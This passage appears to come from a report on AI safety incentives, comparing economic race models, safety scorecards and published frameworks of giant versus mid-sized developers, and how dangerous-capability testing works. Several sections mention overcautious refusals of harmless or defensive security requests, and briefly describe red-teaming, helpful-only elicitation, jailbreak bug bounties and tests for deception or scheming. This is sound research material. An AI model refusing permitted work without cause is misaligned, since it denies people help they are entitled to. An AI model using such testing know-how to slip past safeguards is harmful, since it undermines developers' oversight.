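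### Entrants under less scrutiny

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an established company and a new one competing for users, who choose whichever company's model performs better. Each company labels some of its training data with the most useful answers and the rest with the safest answers, then fits a simple statistical model (a form of linear regression) to the mixture. A company's reputation suffers if its model is too unsafe, and the established company has to meet a stricter safety standard than the new one.

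They give two reasons for the difference in standards. Some rules apply only to developers that use a lot of computing power, and a model with millions of users is more likely to misbehave in front of someone who complains.

The main result is that the entrant can win with finite data even if the established company has an infinite amount. The safe answers shift the established company's model away from the most useful ones, however much data it has. When the established company's data are finite but growing, the entrant at first has to keep pace, but the amount it needs then grows more slowly and eventually stops growing. With a value taken from research on language models, the amount grows in the slower phase as the 0.75 power of the rival's data, so a 16-fold increase for the rival means an 8-fold increase for the entrant.

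The advantage shrinks quickly if the entrant faces a serious standard of its own. A looser standard gives the entrant some extra performance. Halving that gain multiplies the data it needs by nearly 8, or by about 15 when the two standards are closer together.

In this model, treating smaller firms more leniently increases the number of mid-sized developers by helping new firms enter the market, but they enter by being less safe. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of "a race to the bottom for safety". The result also casts doubt on the hope that mid-sized developers will pass the largest developers' practices on to small projects, since a newcomer's advantage in the model comes from not having adopted them.

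The argument applies mainly to safety measures that make the product less useful. Training an AI model to refuse dangerous requests can do this, because the model will sometimes refuse harmless ones. Testing whether it can help somebody build a weapon costs money but doesn't change the product. The economic model therefore gives a reason to expect weaker refusals from mid-sized developers, but has little bearing on whether they run such tests.

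The looser standard is also an assumption, and it may be wrong for firms like Cohere, because banks and governments can be more demanding customers than the public. Jagadeesan and colleagues also leave open whether the entrant survives for long. An entrant that does well will attract more attention from regulators and journalists, so its advantage should fade as it grows.

A little experimental evidence suggests that competitors who are behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 341 people raced in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. They often chose the unsafe option, even in the version with the highest personal risk, and the study links unsafe choices to falling behind. A mid-sized firm is in a somewhat different position from a player who is behind in a two-person game, because it can do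 well without catching up. Cohere, for example, can be years behind the leaders and still have a good business selling to companies that want a Canadian supplier.

### Safety in a supply chain

Competition can also push safety spending up. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms decide how much more to spend on safety, and finally compete for customers.

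Only the agencies suffer losses from accidents, through fines or damaged reputation. These losses fall as safety training data increases, but with diminishing returns. Data the provider adds helps every agency, while data an agency adds helps only that agency.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are part of the agency's reward for safety, but across the industry the gains and losses cancel out. Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency values a given cut in accident costs at (2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ) times what the cut is worth to the whole industry, where *m* is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With four agencies and γ = 0.5, the cut is worth twice as much to the agency as to the industry. Competing agencies therefore spend more on safety than they would if they maximised their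 joint profits. Economists have similarly asked whether competition makes software companies fix security holes faster.

Agencies can spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits and still spend too little, because profits exclude any harm to customers that the agencies don't have to pay for.

The provider may spend too little on safety, because the agencies keep part of the benefit of that work when they bargain over fees. The agencies might all be better off paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately, so none offers to. A subsidy to the provider could make up the shortfall, but shifting existing legal liability from the agencies to the provider would not, because the provider would charge more.

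As more agencies enter, each sells less and spends less on safety, but the provider spends more because its spending benefits more customers. Total safety falls while the agencies still add safety data of their own, and starts to rise only once the provider does so much that they add none. The fixed-cost argument applies here too, because the provider in effect runs a shared safety service for its customers.

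Mid-sized developers such as Mistral are providers in this model, and the number of providers matters very little. Tsoy argues that rival providers would push fees down without changing anyone's spending on safety, as long as switching costs leave providers some profit. Open weights are more of a problem. If the agencies use a free model that nobody earns money by improving, the shared contribution disappears and total safety is generally lower. Z.ai may already face something similar. It lost most of the traffic for GLM-5.3-Flash to rival sellers within weeks, so most of the benefit of making that model safer would now go to other companies' customers.

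Tsoy's model explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. It covers everyday failures such as toxic language and unqualified advice, where the company responsible bears much of the damage. If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, other people bear nearly all the damage, which is far more than the company could ever pay for. So the finding that competition raises safety spending shouldn't be applied to the dangers that safety frameworks mostly address.

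### The case for fewer competitors

In most models that do include catastrophe, having fewer firms is safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

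They also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms than this, each expects to gain from reaching AGI. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win.

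Whether extra resources help depends on the same critical number. Giving each firm more computing power or money can make AGI safer in a small field, where firms have room to spend on both speed and safety, but makes it more dangerous in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of paying for new mid-sized developers to enter.

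*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the argument. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. Gan defines a lab's hurdle as how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before the lab would accept it, measured in percentage points of cumulative hazard, a running total of risk.

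| Number of labs | Hurdle for a month's delay | Share of computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

The hurdle is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the rate at which they discount the future, κ is how strongly arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only one *N*th of the hazard it creates but gets the whole benefit of arriving early. The second grows because each new lab is another rival to take the prize from. With three labs, the first term is 0.75 and the second is 7.5, so most of the hurdle comes from competition for the prize.

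In this model, if all three labs raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. The labs respond by racing harder, which cancels part of the benefit. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, the probability would be 4%.

Having more labs also makes it less likely that one lab's caution will make the others more cautious. When one lab slows down a little, its rivals slow down too if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, where *N* is the number of labs, and they speed up if the prize is smaller. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that value for rivals to slow down, and with four, more than 8 times.

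The exact probabilities deserve little weight. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5–10%. If the true figure were below about 12%, the model could not explain why labs would race at the speed Gan assumes. The direction of the result is more reliable, but it depends partly on how an extra lab changes the danger. Gan's table keeps the total hazard at a given speed the same for any number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, the pressure from the prize peaks at three labs and then declines, since the prize becomes a smaller part of what the labs stand to gain. Total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculated, up to five labs, because more labs could cause a disaster.

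If every lab published its capability discoveries immediately, none could get ahead. Gan finds that they would then all slow to the pace they would have chosen together, however many labs there were. Today's open-weight releases, by contrast, do little to reduce the reward for being first, because they come from developers about three months behind the leaders and don't reveal what the leaders have found.

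### Whether being mid-sized matters

Even if fewer racers would be safer, fewer mid-sized developers might not be. Gan's labs are identical, and each new one has its own full supply of computing power, so the fourth lab in the table is comparable to OpenAI rather than Mistral. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms are also identical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a race to AGI, describes a contest between two identical players as standard for this kind of work. Assuming identical firms makes the mathematics manageable, but it means these models can't separate the effect of a firm's size from the effect of having one more firm.

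Armstrong and colleagues' model allows a partial test because its teams end up with different capabilities. When everyone's capability is known, the winner's level of safety is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the team in second place. Teams below second place don't appear in the formula. If OpenAI and Anthropic are the two leaders, removing MiniMax doesn't change the winner's level of safety, but merging the leaders could change it a lot. A mid-sized developer would matter if it moved into second place, or if the leaders wrongly believed that it was about to.

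Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' argument about a fixed pool of resources seems to have little bearing here, because although a giant lab could use the chips and researchers that a mid-sized firm now has, the amounts are small. Z.ai's known cluster has at most a seventeenth of OpenAI's computing power, so giving it to OpenAI would hardly change how OpenAI balances speed and safety.

So the race models give only weak support for wanting a smaller middle tier. The risk of misuse, which they leave out, is a better argument for it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the risk depends only on the most advanced firm. Those assumptions are reasonable if the main danger is losing control of the world's most capable system, but they don't fit misuse well. For someone who wants help with a cyberattack, a downloadable model that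 is six months behind may be good enough, and easier to abuse than a closed model whose developer monitors its use. Each capable release would then add some danger of its own, and having fewer mid-sized developers could mean fewer untested models in circulation.

A shortage of mid-sized developers could improve or worsen safety, depending on what replaces them. In the fixed-cost example, suppose that testing costs $50 million and two mid-sized developers each have $2 billion to lose. Testing is worth $40 million to each, so neither tests. If they merge, the new firm has $4 billion to lose and testing is worth $80 million to it, so it tests. If they instead break up into 400 projects with $10 million each to lose, none of the projects test. If testing costs only $20 million, both developers test even without merging. A merger would then replace two independent testing programmes with one,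 making it less likely that a problem missed by one programme is caught by another.

By this reasoning, a merger like Cohere's with Aleph Alpha helps testing when tests are expensive and may hurt it when they are cheap. This simple calculation is the only model here in which mid-sized firms have a distinct effect, and they have it because the invented numbers put them close to the threshold. Real mid-sized developers may be well above it and test routinely, or so short of cash that the threshold hardly matters.

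## Scorecards and published commitments

Safety practices seem to have spread fairly well among the largest companies and poorly to mid-sized developers. Eight mid-sized developers promised in 2024 or 2025 to publish a safety framework, and only two had done so by December 2025. Most of the evidence comes from audits of what companies disclose, so it is a better measure of what developers will put in writing than of how carefully they test.

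### How a practice could spread

Safety frameworks are easy to trace because they are public and recent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

The simplest way for other developers to pick up the practice is to adapt Anthropic's document, which anyone can read. METR has also written an example framework for "pre-frontier" developers, which would suit much of the middle tier. Staff may take practices to new employers, although Inflection's staff left a mid-sized developer for a giant company, which doesn't help spread practices to the middle tier. Customers may also ask for evidence of safety before they buy. For example, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treats one scorecard of AI companies as more useful for judging how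 suppliers govern themselves than for ranking their products.

Industry associations can also help. The Frontier Model Forum publishes reports on how to write and apply frameworks, and its members share information about threats. At the end of 2024, all six members were giant labs or very large companies, so mid-sized developers could read the reports but did not receive the information members shared. Finally, governments can persuade companies to make a public pledge with a deadline.

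These routes should differ in when new frameworks appear and what they cover. Imitation alone would probably produce new frameworks slowly, whereas a pledge with a deadline should produce many at about the same time. Demand from customers would spread the practices that protect customers, which may not include testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

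The broadest recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies only in the areas they knew, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, where an A is 4.0 and a D is 1.0. Three of the areas appear below.

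| Company | Size | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Giant lab | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Giant lab | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Giant lab | United States | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | Giant lab | United States | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | Mid-sized | China | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
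| Alibaba | Other large company | China | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Giant lab | United States | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Mid-sized | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Mid-sized | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

At first sight, size predicts the score well. The four labs with the most computing power at the end of 2025 took the top four places, though not in order of computing power. The five giant labs average 1.78, and the three mid-sized developers average 0.56.

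But xAI has far more computing power than Z.ai and ranked below it. Alibaba could afford a far larger safety programme than Z.ai, yet their scores differ by only 0.01, which is much too little to mean anything when reviewers choose their own weights.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the giant labs in the index are all American, while the mid-sized developers are all Chinese or French. Alibaba is the most useful case here because it is Chinese but not short of money. Its low score suggests that Z.ai's low score has a lot to do with being in China.

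The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that Chinese developers must file their algorithms with the government and pass security assessments before launch, and that they make fewer voluntary promises than American ones. A scorecard based on published policies may therefore miss some of what they do. But the government requirements only partly excuse the smaller number of published commitments, because no binding national rule in China explicitly covered the most extreme risks when the institute collected its evidence.

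Leadership also matters. Anthropic scored four times as high as xAI, though both are giant American labs. Of the nine companies, reviewers found Mistral the most dismissive of extreme risks. Z.ai's chief executive was the only one among the nine companies to sign an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Z.ai was also the only mid-sized developer to answer the institute's survey, which covered topics such as external testing and safety teams.

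The grades show no sign that safety practices are spreading from larger developers to smaller ones. Z.ai and DeepSeek both had a D in the previous edition, in December 2025, and have since fallen to a D- and an F, respectively. However, half a year is a short time, and the institute added two indicators between editions.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is an older audit that covers more companies. It examines the sixteen companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing their models and reporting what they found. The audit scores each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and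 settled the rest with their co-authors.

The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Apple signed in July 2024 and had the lowest score, 13.3%, though it had only five months to publish anything before the cut-off.

The September group includes IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce and Adobe, so this isn't simply a difference between large and small companies. The only mid-sized developer in the first group, Inflection, scored 36.7%, 30 points below the next lowest. Without Inflection, the first group would average 74.4%. Wang and colleagues report the same average for the members of the Frontier Model Forum, because they are the same six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The study therefore can't separate the effect of joining an industry body from the effect of signing early or of having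 a lot of money.

Outside those six, size made little difference. The three mid-sized model developers on the list, Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI, averaged 38.9%. Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce, all much larger, averaged 41.7%. (The remaining company, Scale AI, mainly supplies training data.) Inflection had stopped competing by the cut-off, so its score is only partly that of an active competitor.

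The individual indicators are more informative than the totals. Five of the six Forum members had published the results of safety evaluations, and none of the other ten companies had. Cohere, one of those ten, still met five of the seven indicators for public reporting, as many as OpenAI, by describing things like its model's limitations and appropriate uses. Corporate customers need that information, so Cohere's record fits the idea that customers spread only the practices that protect them.

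The scores for red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures, show a similar pattern. Cohere and Stability AI got credit for having outsiders do this, but none of the three mid-sized developers got credit for doing it themselves. An in-house team is a fixed cost, while a firm can hire outsiders for one model at a time. The pattern therefore roughly fits the fixed-cost argument, though it rests on only a handful of yes-or-no scores.

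The totals are slightly inflated for companies that only make text models. Four of the 30 indicators concern ways of marking AI-generated images and sound, and Wang and colleagues gave full credit to companies that produce neither. Without those four, Cohere's score falls from 43% to 35%.

### The Seoul commitments

The clearest test of whether frameworks have spread began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government announced at the time that sixteen companies had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Nvidia and three start-ups, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, just before that summit (MLex, 2025).

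METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, records which of the twenty had published. Sorted by size, it looks like this:

| Size | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Had not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant labs | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | | |
| Other large companies | Amazon, G42, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | IBM, Samsung | |
| Mid-sized developers | Cohere, Magic | | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai |

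All five giant labs and five of the seven other large companies kept the promise. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Only two of the eight mid-sized developers had published.

Some of these classifications are debatable. G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi and Naver is South Korea's main search company, so both have far more money than an independent developer, but their models are no more prominent than Cohere's. Counting both as mid-sized raises the tier's record to four out of ten. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, may be too small for the tier. The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, is a government-funded research centre.

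Country is again part of the explanation. All three Chinese signatories failed to publish, while two of the remaining five mid-sized developers did. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Z.ai was the only leading Chinese developer to sign in Seoul, and that the others did not necessarily stay away for lack of interest. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba signed a separate set of Chinese safety commitments, but none of them has turned those commitments into its own framework. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed such signatures as "generic and used only as a reference".

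The list has barely changed since. The December update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names the same twelve publishers. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no public framework in June 2026. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework, so it may have one that it hasn't published.

The timing suggests that the pledge was the main reason companies published frameworks. METR could find three to compare in August 2024, almost a year after Anthropic published its first. There were twelve by early 2025, around the time of the deadline, and still twelve at the end of that year, all from companies that had signed. Imitation alone should have produced a steadier flow, and at least a few frameworks from companies that had promised nothing. A pledge with a deadline evidently works on large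 companies, but this one worked on few mid-sized ones, and Mistral and Z.ai seem to have faced few visible consequences for missing the date.

The mid-sized developers that did publish safety frameworks made weaker promises than larger ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Magic scored 11%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Together, Magic and Cohere averaged just under 10%, compared with 25% for the giant labs and 17% for the other large companies.

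Every company scored low, partly because the criteria describe what an older and more dangerous industry would do. But a company that copied the best existing promise on each criterion would score 54%. Those promises are all public, so Cohere could have raised its score a lot by copying them, at least on paper.

Cohere seems to have read the other frameworks and disagreed about which risks to cover. Its own framework leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and AI systems that copy themselves, because Cohere considers the research on these dangers too immature. It concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. That list is reasonable for a company selling software to banks and governments, and it again suggests that customers influence which practices a mid-sized developer adopts. METR looked for nine elements in each framework and found four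 in Cohere's. The missing ones include thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development.

G42 came third with 24%, well ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI, the non-profit that did the scoring, had helped write G42's framework, which is a reason to discount the score. The result is also evidence that, with outside help, a company that isn't a leading lab can make more detailed promises than some leading labs do. A non-profit could offer the same help to a mid-sized developer.

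No comparable audit covers small open-weight projects, and even some mid-sized developers are left out. Moonshot, which makes the best open-weight model, is not in the index and did not sign the Seoul commitments.

### Do scorecards just measure communications budgets?

Companies earn credit in all of these audits for writing things down, and a company with a large policy team can write more. The Future of Life Institute counts answering its survey as one of the 37 indicators, and Mistral and DeepSeek did not answer. A firm of three hundred people might reasonably decide that its engineers have more important work to do.

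Stelling and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by scoring only the frameworks, not research papers or reports on individual models, because larger companies publish more of those. The gap between large and mid-sized developers remained. However, writing a framework also takes staff time, so their method removes only part of the bias.

A large budget is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a good score. Apple came last in the White House study, and xAI did badly in the index. METR found seven of its nine elements in Magic's framework and five in Nvidia's, despite Magic's smaller budget. Mistral could surely afford to pay someone to adapt METR's template. More plausibly, its leaders don't consider a framework important, or don't want to promise tests that would be expensive to run. Keeping a promise to test costs much more than writing it, so a mid-sized developer that publishes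 nothing may be more honest than one that copies a giant lab's framework and can't follow it.

The grades for current harms offer a partial check, because reviewers based them partly on safety benchmarks that outsiders can run without the company's help. Z.ai earned a C- there, one step below OpenAI's C. For risk assessment, which depends on what a company reports about its own testing, OpenAI got a C+ and Z.ai an F. So the index probably exaggerates how far Z.ai is behind. This reasoning doesn't extend to Mistral and DeepSeek, whose models also did poorly on the benchmarks. But the current harms grades also reflect military work and lawsuits over harm to users, and a company with more users will usually face more lawsuits.

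Scorecards based on documents can also make a company look better than it is. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on its testing. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI credit for the promise because they were scoring the framework.

Some useful safety work barely appears in a framework. In August 2026, two months after the index's cut-off, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images for unsafe content (SiliconANGLE, *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models*, 2026). A developer writes a rule as a plain question, and the model answers yes or no and gives a safety score. A three-person project could use Shieldstral much more easily than it could follow Anthropic's framework. This may be the best example so far of a mid-sized developer passing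 a practice on to smaller ones, though Shieldstral doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, and anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

### Weaker promises at the top

The practices that mid-sized developers might copy have been changing. Early frameworks included promises to pause if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, the four highest-scoring companies in its index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have since weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

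In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety framework, replacing a promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". xAI, which was never a leader in this area, included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's hacking thresholds.

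The frameworks have improved in other ways. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation and models that act against their developers' intentions, and Meta's now covers loss of control. So a mid-sized developer that copied the current versions would have more dangers to look for, but a vaguer commitment to act on what it found.

A commitment that depends on what competitors do is especially weak for a mid-sized developer. Anthropic is at or near the front, so its rivals might conceivably all stop, and it would then have to seriously consider stopping too. Mistral or Moonshot can nearly always point to a more capable model that someone else has already released. If that counts as a reason to go ahead, the condition will almost never stop them. It is a poor reason when the rival's model is closed and theirs is open-weight, and so easier to misuse. The developers with the most to gain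 from the weaker rule are therefore among those whose releases are hardest to take back.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option of a pause, provided that several well-resourced companies, including some in the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. The best mid-sized developers are only months behind the leaders, so they could catch up during a long pause if the deal left them out. The leaders would therefore be reluctant to stop unless developers like Moonshot and Z.ai stopped too.

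## Records of who tests which models

In spring 2026, all five giant labs published results of dangerous-capability tests on their main models. None of the three mid-sized developers in the same comparison did. Mistral has since done more with a newer model, and outsiders test some models that their developers don't. But outsiders usually start after release and favour models that are already popular or close to the frontier.

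### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which sets out who might misuse the AI, what they would try to do, and what currently stops them. Anthropic, for example, separates help with known biological and chemical weapons from help with new ones. The two need different tests because someone copying a known weapon mostly needs reliable instructions and advice when an experiment fails, while making a new one would take original research.

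Testers then write tasks that stand in for the hard parts. The evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 includes 350 questions about virology experiments that go wrong. The questions are unpublished, so a model can't learn the answers in training. To test hacking skills, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 attack 15 simulated computer networks.

A model can fail a task because it refuses, lacks the right software or gets only one try. Testers try to rule out these causes, a process they call elicitation. They often use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. They also give it tools and let it try many times.

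A developer that pays for only one attempt per task when testing a model will underestimate the danger, because a patient attacker can try again. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 10% for one attempt, 72% for 12 and 96% for 30. OpenAI scored some hacking challenges on 12 attempts, and Meta used up to 30.

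A model's score means little without a human score to compare it with. When 12 experts with PhDs answered OpenAI's questions about 52 laboratory protocols, the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. A better comparison is an uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with the AI's help and another without it. None of the nine companies in the institute's index ran such a trial on the flagship model that the index examined. Anthropic had run trials on the previous version of its model. Google DeepMind used early results from a laboratory trial whose participants had worked with older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

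Finally, a decision rule links results to actions. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the level of ability it considers dangerous, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed that threshold for hacking but didn't reach the dangerous level. Meta found that its Muse Spark model could pose a high biological and chemical risk without safeguards, and released it after judging that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". A developer that releases open weights can't rely on safeguards that users can remove, so the same test result should sometimes lead it to a different decision.

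### What the work costs

Developers describe their tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. The cards usually give the number of tasks and experts, so we can roughly estimate some of the costs.

Anthropic's main hacking tests for Claude Opus 4.7 included 1,507 tasks, 35 challenges with ten attempts each, and 50 browser crashes with five attempts each, for a total of 2,107 runs. Another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, found and exploited unknown software flaws for as little as $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute. At that price, the 2,107 runs would cost about $105,000. Some tests cost more. Britain's AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, an attempt that used the full allowance would cost $500.

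Anthropic also had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Opus 4.7. If each worked 40 hours at $200 an hour (both figures are guesses), their time would cost $88,000. Bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards, are cheaper. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get GPT-5.5 to answer five forbidden biology questions with a single technique, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000.

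A mid-sized developer could afford any of these. They leave out the permanent staff who write the tasks, build the test software and improve the safeguards when results are bad, so a full programme could cost millions. But a firm could still learn a lot about its model for a few hundred thousand dollars. The institute found no public bug bounty at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Mistral.

Delay may deter developers from outside testing more than the cost does. The longest continuous access any outside tester had to OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's model before release lasted between two and three weeks. Three weeks is nearly a quarter of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trails the closed frontier, so the wait would matter to a developer that markets itself as close behind.

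### What giant labs test, and who helps them

The table counts the Future of Life Institute's findings for each company's flagship model in spring 2026. The giant labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the mid-sized developers are Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral.

| What the developer reported | Giant labs (out of 5) | Mid-sized developers (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for biological or chemical weapons | 5 | 0 |
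| Hacking tests as part of a risk assessment | 5 | 0 |
| Tests of whether the model could automate AI research | 4 | 0 |
| Tests for deception or other misaligned behaviour | 5 | 0 |
| Methods for drawing out the model's full ability | 5 | 0 |
| Testing by outsiders before release | 4 | 0 |
| Uplift trial on this model | 0 | 0 |
| Independent review of the developer's own tests | 0 | 0 |

xAI is the exception in the two rows where giant labs score 4. Alibaba, the ninth company, isn't short of money but also reported none of these things.

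The giant labs share a small group of outside testers. Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception, worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. SecureBio and the security firm Irregular each worked with OpenAI and Meta. AISI tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI. Its American counterpart, CAISI, tested GPT-5.5's ability to help with biology and hacking.

These testers are only partly independent. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though AISI, CAISI and the non-profit METR have no financial ties to it. Google DeepMind pays its testers too. Both companies say that payment never depends on the findings, but each ultimately decides what its own system card reports. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish what they found before GPT-5.5's release. OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely when the outside tests finished, so those tests could not have prevented any harm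 from that use.

Even OpenAI can't always get the tester it wants. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, citing limited capacity and a longer project already under way with OpenAI.

### What mid-sized developers publish

Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before release. It published a hacking score for GLM-5, which found 43.2% of the known flaws in CyberGym, a set of tasks built from real open-source software. Z.ai presented the score as evidence of the model's skill, but Anthropic used the same tasks as a safety test, which suggests that Z.ai already does some of the work of safety testing. To turn its score into a risk assessment, Z.ai would need to try harder to draw out the model's full ability and decide in advance what score would be too high. Biology is more difficult,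 because no customer wants to know how well a model can design a pathogen, so Z.ai has no commercial reason to test for it.

Chinese law doesn't require tests like these either. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but requires testing only for whether a model could help with cyberattacks.

Mistral has changed its approach more visibly. The institute found no public mention of outside testing for Mistral Large 3. Mistral announced a preview of that model's successor on October 6, 2026 and held back the weights until the end of the month. In the meantime, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would attack a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". This access is similar to the helpful-only access that OpenAI and Meta gave their testers, and it came before the weights were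 public, when bad results could still have stopped the release.

Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, and by the time it released the weights, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for coding agents, had risen from 28% to 41%. Testing during training avoids a delay, but the outside testers may have spent most of their time on a noticeably weaker model than the one released.

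The release announcement compares open-weight models on two measures. Mistral itself measured how often each model refuses harmful hacking requests. The company Artificial Analysis runs the Cyber Index, which tests how well models find, reproduce and fix security flaws.

| Model | Developer | Harmful requests refused | Cyber Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 97% | 51% |
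| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 94% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 87% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 51% | not given |

Refusal rates vary widely, which suggests that mid-sized developers put very different amounts of work into safeguards. But a refusal rate applies only to the model as supplied, and someone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. For an open-weight model, the second column is probably a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

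Mistral has a commercial reason to want fewer refusals. On one part of the Cyber Index, where the model must reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it, the preview scored 82%, while several leading closed models scored near zero because they refused. Security teams need this ability, and Mistral reasonably argues that blocking it hurts defenders. But reproducing a vulnerability is also useful to attackers, so a model that does it well needs more careful evaluation before release.

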